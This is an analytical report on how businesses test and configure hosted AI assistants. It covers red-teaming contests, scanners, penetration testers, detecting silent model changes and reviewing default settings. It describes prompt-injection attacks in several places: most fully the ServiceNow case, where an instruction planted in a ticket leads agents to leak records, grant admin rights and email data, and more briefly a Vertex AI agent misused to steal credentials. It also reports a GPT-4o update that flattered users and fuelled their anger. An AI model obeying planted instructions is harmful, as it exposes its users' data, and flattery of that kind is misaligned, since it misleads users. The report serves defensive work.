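Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these rates and the 27.1 per cent from 2025 does not show that agents had become far safer, because the two contests calculated success rates differently. In 2025, the organisers divided successes by user sessions, each of which could presumably contain several attempts. In the later contest, they divided by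 individual attempts, which gives 3.2 per cent overall. Dividing the same successes by the attacks that participants formally submitted for judging would give 12.8 per cent.

Security probably did improve somewhat. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas every model in the earlier contest failed in all of them. But Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, while the earlier models faced an average of about 80,000 each. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over a longer exchange.

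The comparison between models is more useful to a buyer than the attack success rates. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in security and that more capable models were not reliably more secure. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A consultant who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore probably get a clean result, which is little evidence that the model is secure. One participant's nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a single discovery can threaten many products.

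Old contest attacks quickly lose their value as a test. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks from Gray Swan's contests now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but the researchers' own agents still found new attacks that worked on Gemini. Gray Swan has responded by repeating the contest, with five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, which should be closer to what customers buy than a simulated setting is.

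### Scanners, human testers and AI testers

Most customers can't run a prize contest. They can run a scanner, hire people or set an AI agent to work.

Prompt scanners send a model large numbers of hostile prompts and grade the answers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from Dreadnode, which makes a competing tool, lists Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo among the most widely used. Scanners cover many kinds of known attack cheaply, but somebody has to configure them, and their grading can be poor. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners and checked their verdicts against more than a thousand hand-graded answers. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37 per cent. It mostly looked for particular strings of text, and the tools that used a language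 model to grade answers did better. The versions tested are now old, but Nasr and colleagues also found that attacks can fool AI graders, so they checked all their own apparent successes by hand.

A customer that has the source code can scan that too. *RealVuln* (2026) compared code scanners on a 100-point scale that penalises missed flaws more heavily than false alarms. Three established rule-based tools scored between 7 and 18, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, scored about 52. Roughly 78 per cent of the model's reports were correct, but it found only about half the flaws.

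In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents carry out conventional penetration tests on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The university already required monthly vulnerability scans, yet each of the ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. Together they found 49 different flaws, but no individual found more than 13, and most flaws were found by only one or two people. A company that hires a single tester for a week is therefore likely to miss many flaws.

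The better version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own AI system, came second overall. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with the paper's figure of $60 for a professional. The gap may be wider in practice, since the researchers paid participants $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. But a researcher watched the AI agents the whole time, ready to stop them, and a customer would have to pay for that too. The agents raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with graphical interfaces. They ran on 2025 models, so newer models would probably do better on both.

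| Method | Coverage | Cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt scanner | Many known attacks; only some tools adapt them to the product | Free software, plus model use and staff time | Up to 37% wrong in detecting successes (Brokman and colleagues) |
| AI code scanner | Source code only; the best general-purpose model found about half the flaws (*RealVuln*) | Model use and staff time | About 22% of that model's reports were false |
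| Human penetration testers | Varied and inventive; 3 to 13 valid findings each (Lin and colleagues) | About $60 an hour | Eight of the ten made no false reports |
| AI penetration testers | Systematic, with many lines of attack at once; weak on graphical interfaces in 2025 | From $18 an hour | 18% and 45% of reports false for two versions of ARTEMIS |

Automated attacks are also improving relative to human ones in tests of the model itself. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that the participants in their contest together broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69 per cent. Nine months later, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) described in *GPT-Red* a model that OpenAI had trained to carry out attacks. It succeeded more often than human testers had on the same contest scenarios. They caution that people may still think of scenarios or whole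 classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. For a customer, a sensible combination is probably a scanner to try a wide range of attacks, an AI tester to pursue them persistently, and a person to decide what would hurt the company and check the results.

### Why a vendor's score may not carry over

Vendors increasingly publish their own test scores. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection test by Gray Swan. Such a ranking can help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed in the buyer's own product.

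The same model can behave very differently depending on what it is connected to. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting the model operate a browser.

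The damage from an attack also depends on permissions and data. The vendor's test files don't include a salary folder that somebody forgot to restrict, and its simulated agent may have fewer rights than an employee's account. The same successful injection could therefore expose one harmless document in the vendor's test but thousands of contracts at the customer. Having different data doesn't protect the customer much, since the attacks that NIST's testers developed for a simulated office also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat systems.

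A score can also make a product look worse than it is. Wallace and colleagues say that their measurements overstate what real attackers could do, because the tests left out the safeguards around the model. An assistant that reads only documents written by trusted staff also faces fewer attacks than one that opens email from strangers. To use a vendor's score, the customer needs to know which tools the agent had, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker made and whether the attacker could adapt.

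### What vendors can test that customers cannot

There is a good case for leaving most of this work to the vendor, because a customer with 30 wordings can't come close to what the vendor can do. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it used for the equivalent stage of training its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red practised against many past models and often saw a target's full record of actions and the probabilities behind its choice of words, which customers normally can't see. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the contest scenarios fell below 4 per cent.

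Vendors can also learn about weaknesses in their products from attack contests and hired testers. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models, and the public received a set of 95 attacks that had worked only on an openly available model. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot and says it resolved the findings.

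Even testing on this scale leaves gaps. OpenAI used the same attacker to train GPT-5.6 and to test it, which could make the model look more secure than it is. Wallace and colleagues guarded against this by keeping entire scenarios and the strongest attacks out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of the attacks in these held-out tests. Aim and Varonis found the EchoLeak and SearchLeak vulnerabilities in Copilot without the access to its code that Microsoft has.

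The vendor is much better placed to measure how easily a model follows hostile text, and most customers would waste money trying to match its tests. But the vendor doesn't know which folders a customer has left open, or which combination of connectors it has switched on. Those were the problems the company in the worked example could fix itself. Customers should generally assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and use their own tests to find out what would happen next.

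An easy first test is to have a test user openly ask the assistant to do each forbidden thing, such as sending a marked contract to an outside address. If the assistant lacks the tool or the permission, an injected instruction using the same account will probably fail too. If the model has both but declines, the customer learns little, because a better-worded request may succeed.

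## Repeated checks for unannounced changes in hosted models

The vendor of a hosted service can change it the day after a customer finishes testing it. The vendor may replace the model with a newer version, or compress it by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. It may also rewrite the system prompt, adjust the guardrails, give the model a new tool or send some requests to a different model. Even new hardware can alter the answers slightly. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that the usual health checks miss these changes because they measure only whether a service is running and how fast it responds. After an unannounced change, earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

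### Two cases that vendors explained

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic and would validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. A customer could not have told from the name "GPT-4o" which version they were using, because ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025).

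Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, got worse in March and April 2026 because of three changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to reduce long delays. It reversed this on 7 April. A second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug caused it to be cleared at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which lowered code quality, and removed it four days later.

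Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first its own tests did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model and the API, the interface through which other programs use it, were unaffected. A customer monitoring Claude through the API would therefore have seen no change while its programmers' coding assistant, Claude Code, got worse. Even in Claude Code, a check that started a new conversation each time would have missed the 26 March bug.

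### A two-sample test

A customer can look for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers with a baseline it collected during its security test. Even an unchanged model won't give exactly the same answers, so the customer needs a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check which model a service is running with simple prompts that ask it to choose from a short list, such as colours or numbers. Models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain options, and these preferences differ between models.

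Suppose a customer asks a model to pick blue, green or red. The customer sends this prompt 1,000 times on the day of the security test and 100 times a month later.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline answers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| New answers | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| New answers expected if nothing has changed | 58.6 | 30.9 | 10.5 |

The customer calculates the expected numbers by pooling all 1,100 answers. Blue accounts for 645 of them, or 58.6 per cent, so 100 answers should include about 58.6 blues. For each colour, the customer squares the gap between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. This gives 3.17, 2.67 and 1.98. The same calculation for the baseline row adds 0.78. The total, 8.60, is the chi-squared statistic.

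With three possible answers and an unchanged model, the statistic exceeds 5.99 about 5 per cent of the time and reaches 8.60 or more about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the customer uses 5.99 as the threshold, the result of 8.60 raises an alarm.

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for daily checks because it would produce about 18 false alarms a year and a 79 per cent chance of at least one in any 30 days. Raising the threshold to 13.8 cuts this to about one false alarm every three years, but then the test would miss the change in the example. A better approach is to respond to the first alarm by asking the model more questions. If the distribution of the model's answers really has shifted this much, another 400 answers would typically give a statistic well over 20.

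The test is much weaker if the vendor changes the model for only some requests. Suppose it sends a fifth of requests to a cheaper model that picks blue 20 per cent of the time, green 50 and red 30. The customer would then expect 52 blues, 34 greens and 14 reds in 100 answers, which give a statistic of only 2.9.

### Whether the advertised model is the one answering

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied a two-sample test to longer answers. They asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and measured how often two answers had the same text in the same position. If the vendor's answers resemble the original model's less than answers from the same source resemble each other, the vendor may be running something different. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as compression at a median rate of 77.4 per cent.

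In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which vendors serve models). The vendors said all of them ran Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could compare their answers with those of the originals. Eleven endpoints gave different answers, some differing by as much as a different model's would. Only two of the nine vendors had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, a vendor that passed every test, although the company did not see the results before publication.

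Customers who buy through a reseller have an extra reason to check, because the reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with obscure factual questions at the edge of what a model knows. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, while other models answer differently. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials or in 28 later ones with newer models, but with only 44 trials in total, the rule of three still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

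The test flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints, six of them advertised as Claude models. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the official service's but not why, so Fang and colleagues treat it as a screening result. A customer could afford to repeat the test often, since checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the newer models, cost about $0.67 once the researchers had prepared the questions.

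### How often hosted models change

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some vendors return the highest of these as log probabilities, which reveal much more than the chosen token does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

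The researchers had no independent record to check these suspected changes against. When they asked some of the vendors about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method is cheap, at an estimated $0.14 a year for hourly checks of GPT-4.1. But it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors.

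A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, collecting three answers to each prompt. When two words are equally likely, all three answers will start with the same word a quarter of the time, so relying on a single prompt would cause frequent false alarms. The researchers therefore averaged over several prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

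The checks detected changes at eight endpoints. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

Leshin and colleagues, most of whom work for the organisation behind a monitoring service, also had one alarm confirmed when the vendor Parasail told them it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In their controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model, compression and new serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in the randomness of the answers. Its alarms were less useful for one DeepInfra endpoint in November 2025, where nearly every check registered a change. The monitor detected no changes in the same model as served by its developer, Moonshot, at the time.

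### Missed changes and false alarms

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest vendor could avoid detection. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished compressed models from the originals no better than chance. The test from *Model Equality Testing* also did no better than chance when the vendor substituted only 20 per cent of the answers. A vendor could also recognise well-known test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since it can seldom give its exact size and the vendor can instruct it in the system prompt to give a false name.

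Newer tests are better at detecting partial substitution. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected a budget model 95 per cent of the time once it handled 15 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models. The simulated vendor chose at random which requests to send to the budget model, so the results don't cover a vendor that recognises the test.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest vendors also alter answers through undocumented settings and default system prompts. It proposes a test to distinguish these changes from substituting another model for some requests. A new setting usually shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution makes some individual answers very odd.

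Whether an alarm caused by a new system prompt or setting is false depends on what the customer wants to know. Fang and colleagues ran an older test, from 2024, on unchanged models with various system prompts and settings, and it raised alarms in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test raised none, so it suits a customer that suspects a reseller of swapping models. But a test that ignores system prompts is the wrong choice for a customer relying on old security test results, because a new system prompt could affect whether an attack works.

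Even sensitive tests can miss large changes. Miao and colleagues tried 26 changes of settings on the same model. Some minor changes caused frequent alarms, but certain large ones caused none in 100 checks of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Identifying the model also leaves some things unknown. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes between a model's family, its exact version, the endpoint and the routing of each request, and notes that evidence about one does not prove the others.

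A question about colours also reveals little about guardrails or tools, because it contains nothing to block and needs no tool to answer. Customers should therefore regularly repeat some of their own security tests through the product their staff use, within the vendor's limits on automated traffic. One good test is an attack that the vendor has supposedly blocked. If it failed 100 times after the fix and now works once, the customer should investigate without waiting for a statistical test.

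Vendors could offer stronger evidence by running models on trusted hardware, which can prove what code and model file are in use. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the throughput of a small model under heavy load by less than 3 per cent. The method requires the vendor's cooperation, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also would not have detected the Claude Code problems if it covered only the model.

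### What version pinning and deprecation notices cover

Customers who use an API can often pin a version, which means requesting a specific release, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of whatever the vendor currently offers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no change in that release between June and December 2025. The vendor of a finished assistant normally chooses the model, so its customers may be unable to pin a version.

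A pin is a commitment to keep the model the same, but it doesn't necessarily cover the serving software, or the system prompt, guardrails and tools in an application built around the model. A precise name also doesn't guarantee that the model is still available, as Together AI's redirect showed. Programs that requested the old Mistral model would have received answers from its replacement, and their owners might not have known unless they read the changelog.

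A vendor uses a deprecation notice to announce that it will withdraw a model version, usually with a date and a suggested replacement. This gives customers time to test the replacement. The notice doesn't cover changes to versions that remain on sale, so customers who want to detect them still need to run their own checks.

### Whether to pin

Pinning a model version makes security tests comparable over time. If attacks succeed more often this month than last, and the model is the same, the customer can look for the cause in its own settings or in better attacks. But vendors also change models to resist newly discovered attacks, and may deliver those improvements only in a new version. For instance, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a customer pinned to an older model would not have benefited from that training. If the vendor instead repairs the pinned version without announcing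 it, the customer is better protected, but its old test results no longer apply. An outside check would flag this repair in the same way as a harmful change.

New versions aren't always safer, as the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed. For an assistant that can send email or move money, it is probably best to pin the model version but test each new one promptly, and switch if it does at least as well against the customer's own test attacks. If the new version resists a known attack that the pinned one doesn't, keeping test results comparable with earlier ones is a poor reason to delay switching. A customer with no time to repeat its tests gains little from pinning and is probably better off with the vendor's updates.

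## What reviews of vendor-supplied settings have found

A customer that pins its model still has to decide what the surrounding product may read, keep and do. Every customer starts with the default configuration, the settings the vendor ships. A configuration review compares those defaults with safer values and checks whether each setting works. Administrators can do much of this review without the vendor's help, even for a hosted service.

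### What the settings control and what they can't repair

An assistant usually has the same access as the person using it, so the settings that matter most may be ones that predate it, such as folder permissions. Administrators can also limit use of the assistant itself. According to Google's *Context-aware access controls are available for Gemini Enterprise in the Admin console* (2026), they can now restrict access to Gemini Enterprise, an AI product for businesses, by region and by how secure the user's device is. These restrictions help against someone who has stolen a password, but not when an authorised employee asks about a document that contains an attacker's instructions, or when somebody has left a salary folder open to all staff.

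Switching off a connector reliably keeps a manipulated model out of a mailbox or drive, but it doesn't recover data that has already leaked, and staff lose a feature they may want. New connectors can also be on by default. In a 2025 notice reposted by Devicebase, Google told administrators that the Gemini app would keep its access to Workspace apps, Google's office software, after the trial version ended unless they changed a setting.

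Training and retention settings control what the vendor does with data on its own servers. Opting out of training keeps later conversations out of future models but can't remove what a model has already learned. A short retention period leaves less data for a thief to steal, but also less for the customer to examine after an incident. The vendor may also set a minimum retention period. *Google Gemini*, a review by the UK government's environment department, Defra, notes that Google keeps recent chats for 72 hours in every version of the product.

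Log settings determine what an investigator can see later. Defra found that administrators could see which files Gemini had opened, when and for which user, but not the user's questions or Gemini's answers. An investigator could therefore learn that Gemini had opened a contract without learning whether the employee or a planted instruction had asked for it. Google planned to log more, but even a complete log can't prevent a theft.

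Making a guardrail stricter catches more attacks but usually also blocks more legitimate requests. Google Cloud tells customers to turn on its Model Armor guardrail for models on its agent platform, partly to reduce prompt injection. A stricter setting doesn't repair the model, though, and Nasr and colleagues got most of their adaptive attacks past Model Armor.

Rules on outgoing network traffic can stop a product from contacting unknown servers, although EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through Microsoft services on the approved list. Approval settings require a person's consent before the product sends a message or changes a record. They work only if that person reads the request before agreeing, and requiring approval to send messages doesn't limit what the model reads.

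### A protection that depended on signing in

Ontario's government had approved only one generative AI website for its roughly 55,000 staff, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The province relied on its Enterprise Data Protection feature, which deletes conversations after a certain time, prevents Microsoft from viewing them and keeps them out of training. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that staff could bypass this protection by opening Copilot Chat in Google Chrome or Mozilla Firefox without signing in to their government account.

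Ontario's computers automatically signed staff in to Microsoft's Edge browser, which switched the protection on, but other browsers did not always sign them in. Microsoft ties the protection to a work or school account, and according to an early-2025 version of its *Manage Copilot*, anyone who isn't signed in gets the personal version of Copilot. An administrator who tested the protection only in Edge would have found it working.

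The auditor recommended blocking Copilot Chat in browsers other than Edge and warning staff about those browsers. The ministry agreed but said it was still evaluating its options. Blocking Copilot Chat in Chrome and Firefox would stop staff from reaching the personal version in the ways the auditor found, but the protection depends on the account, not the browser. The block would also remove protected access from employees who had signed in properly in Chrome. Someone who signed out in Edge might still reach the personal version.

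In 2024, Microsoft suggested blocking the web addresses of the personal version of Copilot or redirecting them to the work version. It now points administrators to tenant restrictions, which control the accounts people can sign in with. Microsoft also warns that it can't support blocking addresses as a way to manage Copilot Chat, because this may cause failures in other office applications.

In Adam Fowler IT's *Microsoft says use tenant restrictions to block personal Copilot access* (2026), an administrator describes having to work out how to set up tenant restrictions. The restrictions could block personal Microsoft accounts for everybody but not for selected staff. Restricting sign-ins may also do little about people who don't sign in, which was the gap in Ontario.

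The audit is good evidence that the gap existed, but it does not give the number of staff who used Copilot Chat without protection, and it reports no resulting leak. Copilot Chat made up only about 6 per cent of staff's use of popular generative AI websites between April and August 2025, so most of the exposure was probably on other sites, which fixing the gap would not have affected. The ministry has since reported about 23,000 monthly users of Copilot Chat and says it has blocked high-risk AI sites, but the auditor has not yet checked those statements.

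### Risky defaults that vendors called intended

Ontario's default was safe for staff who used the expected browser. With some other products, customers who simply accept the defaults are at risk.

ServiceNow sells software for handling helpdesk tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another to finish a task. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, found that three defaults made this possible: the standard models supported it, ServiceNow automatically put agents deployed in the same place into one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the rest of its team.

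Costello tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorised tickets and one that could read, create and change records. From an account that could only create tickets, he submitted one with an instruction in its description for any agent reading it to copy in the contents of another ticket he had no permission to open. He then used an administrator's account to run the categorising agent on his ticket. That agent called on the second one, which copied in the confidential text using the administrator's privileges, and Costello could read it from the first account. In other tests, he got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests.

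ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. He agreed that it was not a bug, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025). Some of ServiceNow's other defaults were safer. For example, a setting that makes an agent run all its tools without approval is off by default. Costello recommends requiring approval for any tool that changes records or sends email, and giving each team only the agents it needs for one task.

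AppOmni sells a product that watches for such attacks, so it gains from publicising them. But the test is specific enough for a customer to repeat on its own system. There is little other evidence, since the AI Agent Index, a project hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no public record of outside security testing for what appears to be the same product.

For Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built an agent on Vertex AI, a Google platform on which customers build their own agents. They gave it a tool that collected the credentials of its default service account, the identity a program uses in place of a person's login. With those credentials, they could read everything in the project's cloud storage and download some of Google's own restricted software.

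The account's credentials also let it contact a broad list of Google services, including Gmail and Drive, and customers could not edit the list. To open anyone's mail, the account would still have needed a separate permission that Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 attacked an agent that it had deployed itself in a controlled environment, although the title of OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) could suggest attacks on real customers.

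Google rewrote its documentation and changed how customers deploy agents built with its development kit. It also advised customers to replace the default service account with their own, with only the permissions the agent needs. When Unit 42 asked whether an attacker could tamper with the software that Google supplies to all customers, Google said that controls prevented the service account from altering it.

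Two months earlier, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had described related weaknesses in the same platform. The more serious one was in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads large computing jobs across many machines. Someone with the read-only Viewer role could click a link in Google's console and get full control of the main machine. They could then take its service account's credentials and use them to read and change stored data. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team.

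All these attacks require some existing access, such as an account that can create tickets or permission to change an agent's code, so Google and ServiceNow can fairly say that a stranger could not have carried them out. The Viewer case still seems hard to defend, because customers give people a read-only role so that they can't change anything.

How the vendor classifies a risky default determines who has to fix it. Aim's Adir Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability and fixed it for everyone at once. ServiceNow and Google described their cases as intended behaviour, which left customers to change the settings themselves. Under the CVE Program's rules, insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities,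 but none of those who found the ServiceNow or Vertex AI problems reported receiving a CVE number for them.

### A review of one product

The table applies this kind of review to Copilot Chat. The defaults come from Microsoft and, for sensitive data in prompts, from a separate Microsoft guide. The safer values suit an organisation that handles confidential records, but other organisations could reasonably choose differently.

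| Setting | Default | Safer value | How the customer verifies it | What remains unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Data Protection | On when the user signs in with a work account | Also block personal Microsoft accounts on work devices | Open Copilot in every installed browser: signed out, with a personal account and with a work account | Whether Microsoft deletes prompts on time and keeps them out of training |
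| Web search | On for most customers; off for US government community cloud and defence customers | Off for teams with confidential material | From a test account in each team, ask about that morning's news | What became of queries already sent to Bing |
| Reading web pages and PDFs open in Edge | Users can switch it on or off themselves | Blocked by policy for the same teams | Open a page containing a made-up code and ask Copilot what the code is | Whether Copilot read confidential pages before the change |
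| Who can use Copilot Chat | Anyone with an eligible licence | Named groups only | Sign in as someone outside those groups and go straight to the chat page | Whether a later update will add another way in |
| Blocking sensitive data in prompts | In preview, so some customers may not have it yet | Block payment card and health numbers | Type in a fake number in the right format | How much sensitive text gets past the rules |

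These checks test what the product does because the settings pages alone can mislead. If an administrator has never configured the web search policy, search is normally on unless the organisation has disabled a broader setting called optional connected experiences. For the two groups of US government customers in the table, search is always off when the policy is unconfigured. A reviewer who sees "not configured" therefore needs to know the type of customer and the other setting to tell whether staff can search the web.

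Administrators can unpin Copilot Chat from the menus of some applications, but this hides the feature without removing it, and staff can still reach it by going directly to its address. Since 28 January 2026, unpinning has had no effect in the main Copilot app anywhere in the world. A review in 2025 might have recorded the chat as hidden there, and that record would now be wrong even if the organisation had changed nothing.

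Similar names add to the confusion. Microsoft gave different names to its work and personal assistants in January 2025, but has since renamed the work version Microsoft Copilot Chat, while the personal version is called Microsoft Copilot. Staff who have learned to use only "the approved Copilot" could easily open the wrong one.

Much of the last column concerns what happens to data once it reaches Microsoft's servers. A customer can see whether Copilot blocked a fake card number, but not whether Microsoft deleted a conversation. If an old conversation disappears from an employee's screen, Microsoft may have erased it or only stopped displaying it.

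### Independent baselines and vendors' guides

Few customers have time to work out a safe value for every setting. Government agencies and non-profits publish baselines, which are lists of recommended settings, and vendors publish hardening guides for their own products.

CISA's baselines come closest to what a customer of a hosted assistant needs. NIST's *Google Workspace Gemini 1.0.1 Checklist Revisions* (2026) records that CISA published version 1.0.1 of a baseline for Gemini in Google Workspace on 27 July 2026. NIST's *Google Workspace Gmail 1.0.1 Checklist Details* (2026) still listed a companion baseline for Gmail, published the same day, as a "candidate". Under CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a directive on cloud settings, federal agencies must apply CISA's finalised baselines. Any baseline that goes a year without an update drops out of the scheme, which makes sense for products that change this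 often.

CISA also supplies a free program that compares a Google Workspace customer's settings with the baselines. CISA's *SCuBA security baseline assessment tool* warns that the program is at an early stage and that its results could be wrong, so customers should check a sample by hand.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security standards, has been quick to publish guidance on AI, but the advice is mostly general. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* acknowledges that its main list of security controls predates the use of generative AI as an enterprise platform. In 2026, CIS released guides on language models, on agents and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It wrote them with Astrix and Cequence, two companies that sell security products. A workbook that CIS published on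 27 July helps an organisation assign each control to somebody and track progress. The workbook includes limiting an agent's permissions, but customers still have to find the relevant settings in ServiceNow or Vertex AI themselves.

CIS publishes benchmarks that specify individual settings for named products. Version 7.0.0 of its Microsoft 365 benchmark came out on 19 May 2026 with 21 new controls and about 55 updated ones, according to OneAdvanced's *What's new CIS Microsoft 365 Foundations Benchmark v7.0.0*. Microsoft 365 is a large suite, so customers should check that the benchmark covers the Copilot features they use before treating a good result as evidence about those features.

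NIST's work was at an earlier stage. A control overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST aimed to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. By January 2026, it had reached the outline stage for predictive AI and was taking comments on its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) until 13 February, before writing the draft. At that point, a customer buying a chatbot or an agent could get a list of topics but no finished controls.

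Vendors' guides are usually more exact. They name the policy to change and can describe a new feature on the day it appears. Microsoft has also built recommendations into its products. Its Secure Score, which rates a customer's settings, now includes advice on securing AI. The guidebook Office 365 IT Pros added this topic in October 2026.

Vendors want customers to use their products more. Microsoft's guide to managing Copilot Chat includes a video on the advantages of pinning the Copilot app to the Windows taskbar, and Google Cloud recommends its own guardrail in its hardening advice. An independent baseline is more likely than a vendor's guide to recommend turning a feature off. A customer could start with CISA's or CIS's list where one covers the product, use the vendor's guide to find each setting, and then test the few settings that protect its most sensitive data.

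### Who should choose the safe setting

Vendors argue that customers must configure a product for their own needs. A vendor can't know which of a customer's folders contain salary data, or whether its helpdesk agents need to work together. A hospital and an advertising agency may want opposite settings for web search. If every useful feature were off by default, many customers would conclude that the product didn't work, and some would turn everything on at once. On this view, Google's advice to replace the default service account is right, since only the customer knows which files its agent needs.

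Advocates of secure defaults reply that most customers never make these choices. Anbazhagan (2026) argued this about Microsoft 365 in *29 New Controls, No Action Required*, writing that the "vast majority" of administrators don't know about certain risky defaults until somebody shows them a report. Anbazhagan gives no figures for this and writes for Abnormal, which sells such reports. Costello also observed that ServiceNow customers often don't realise that their agents share a team. Both are plausible impressions from people who see many customers' systems. Scans that count AI servers open to the internet without a login give firmer evidence on neglected settings, but only for self-hosted software.

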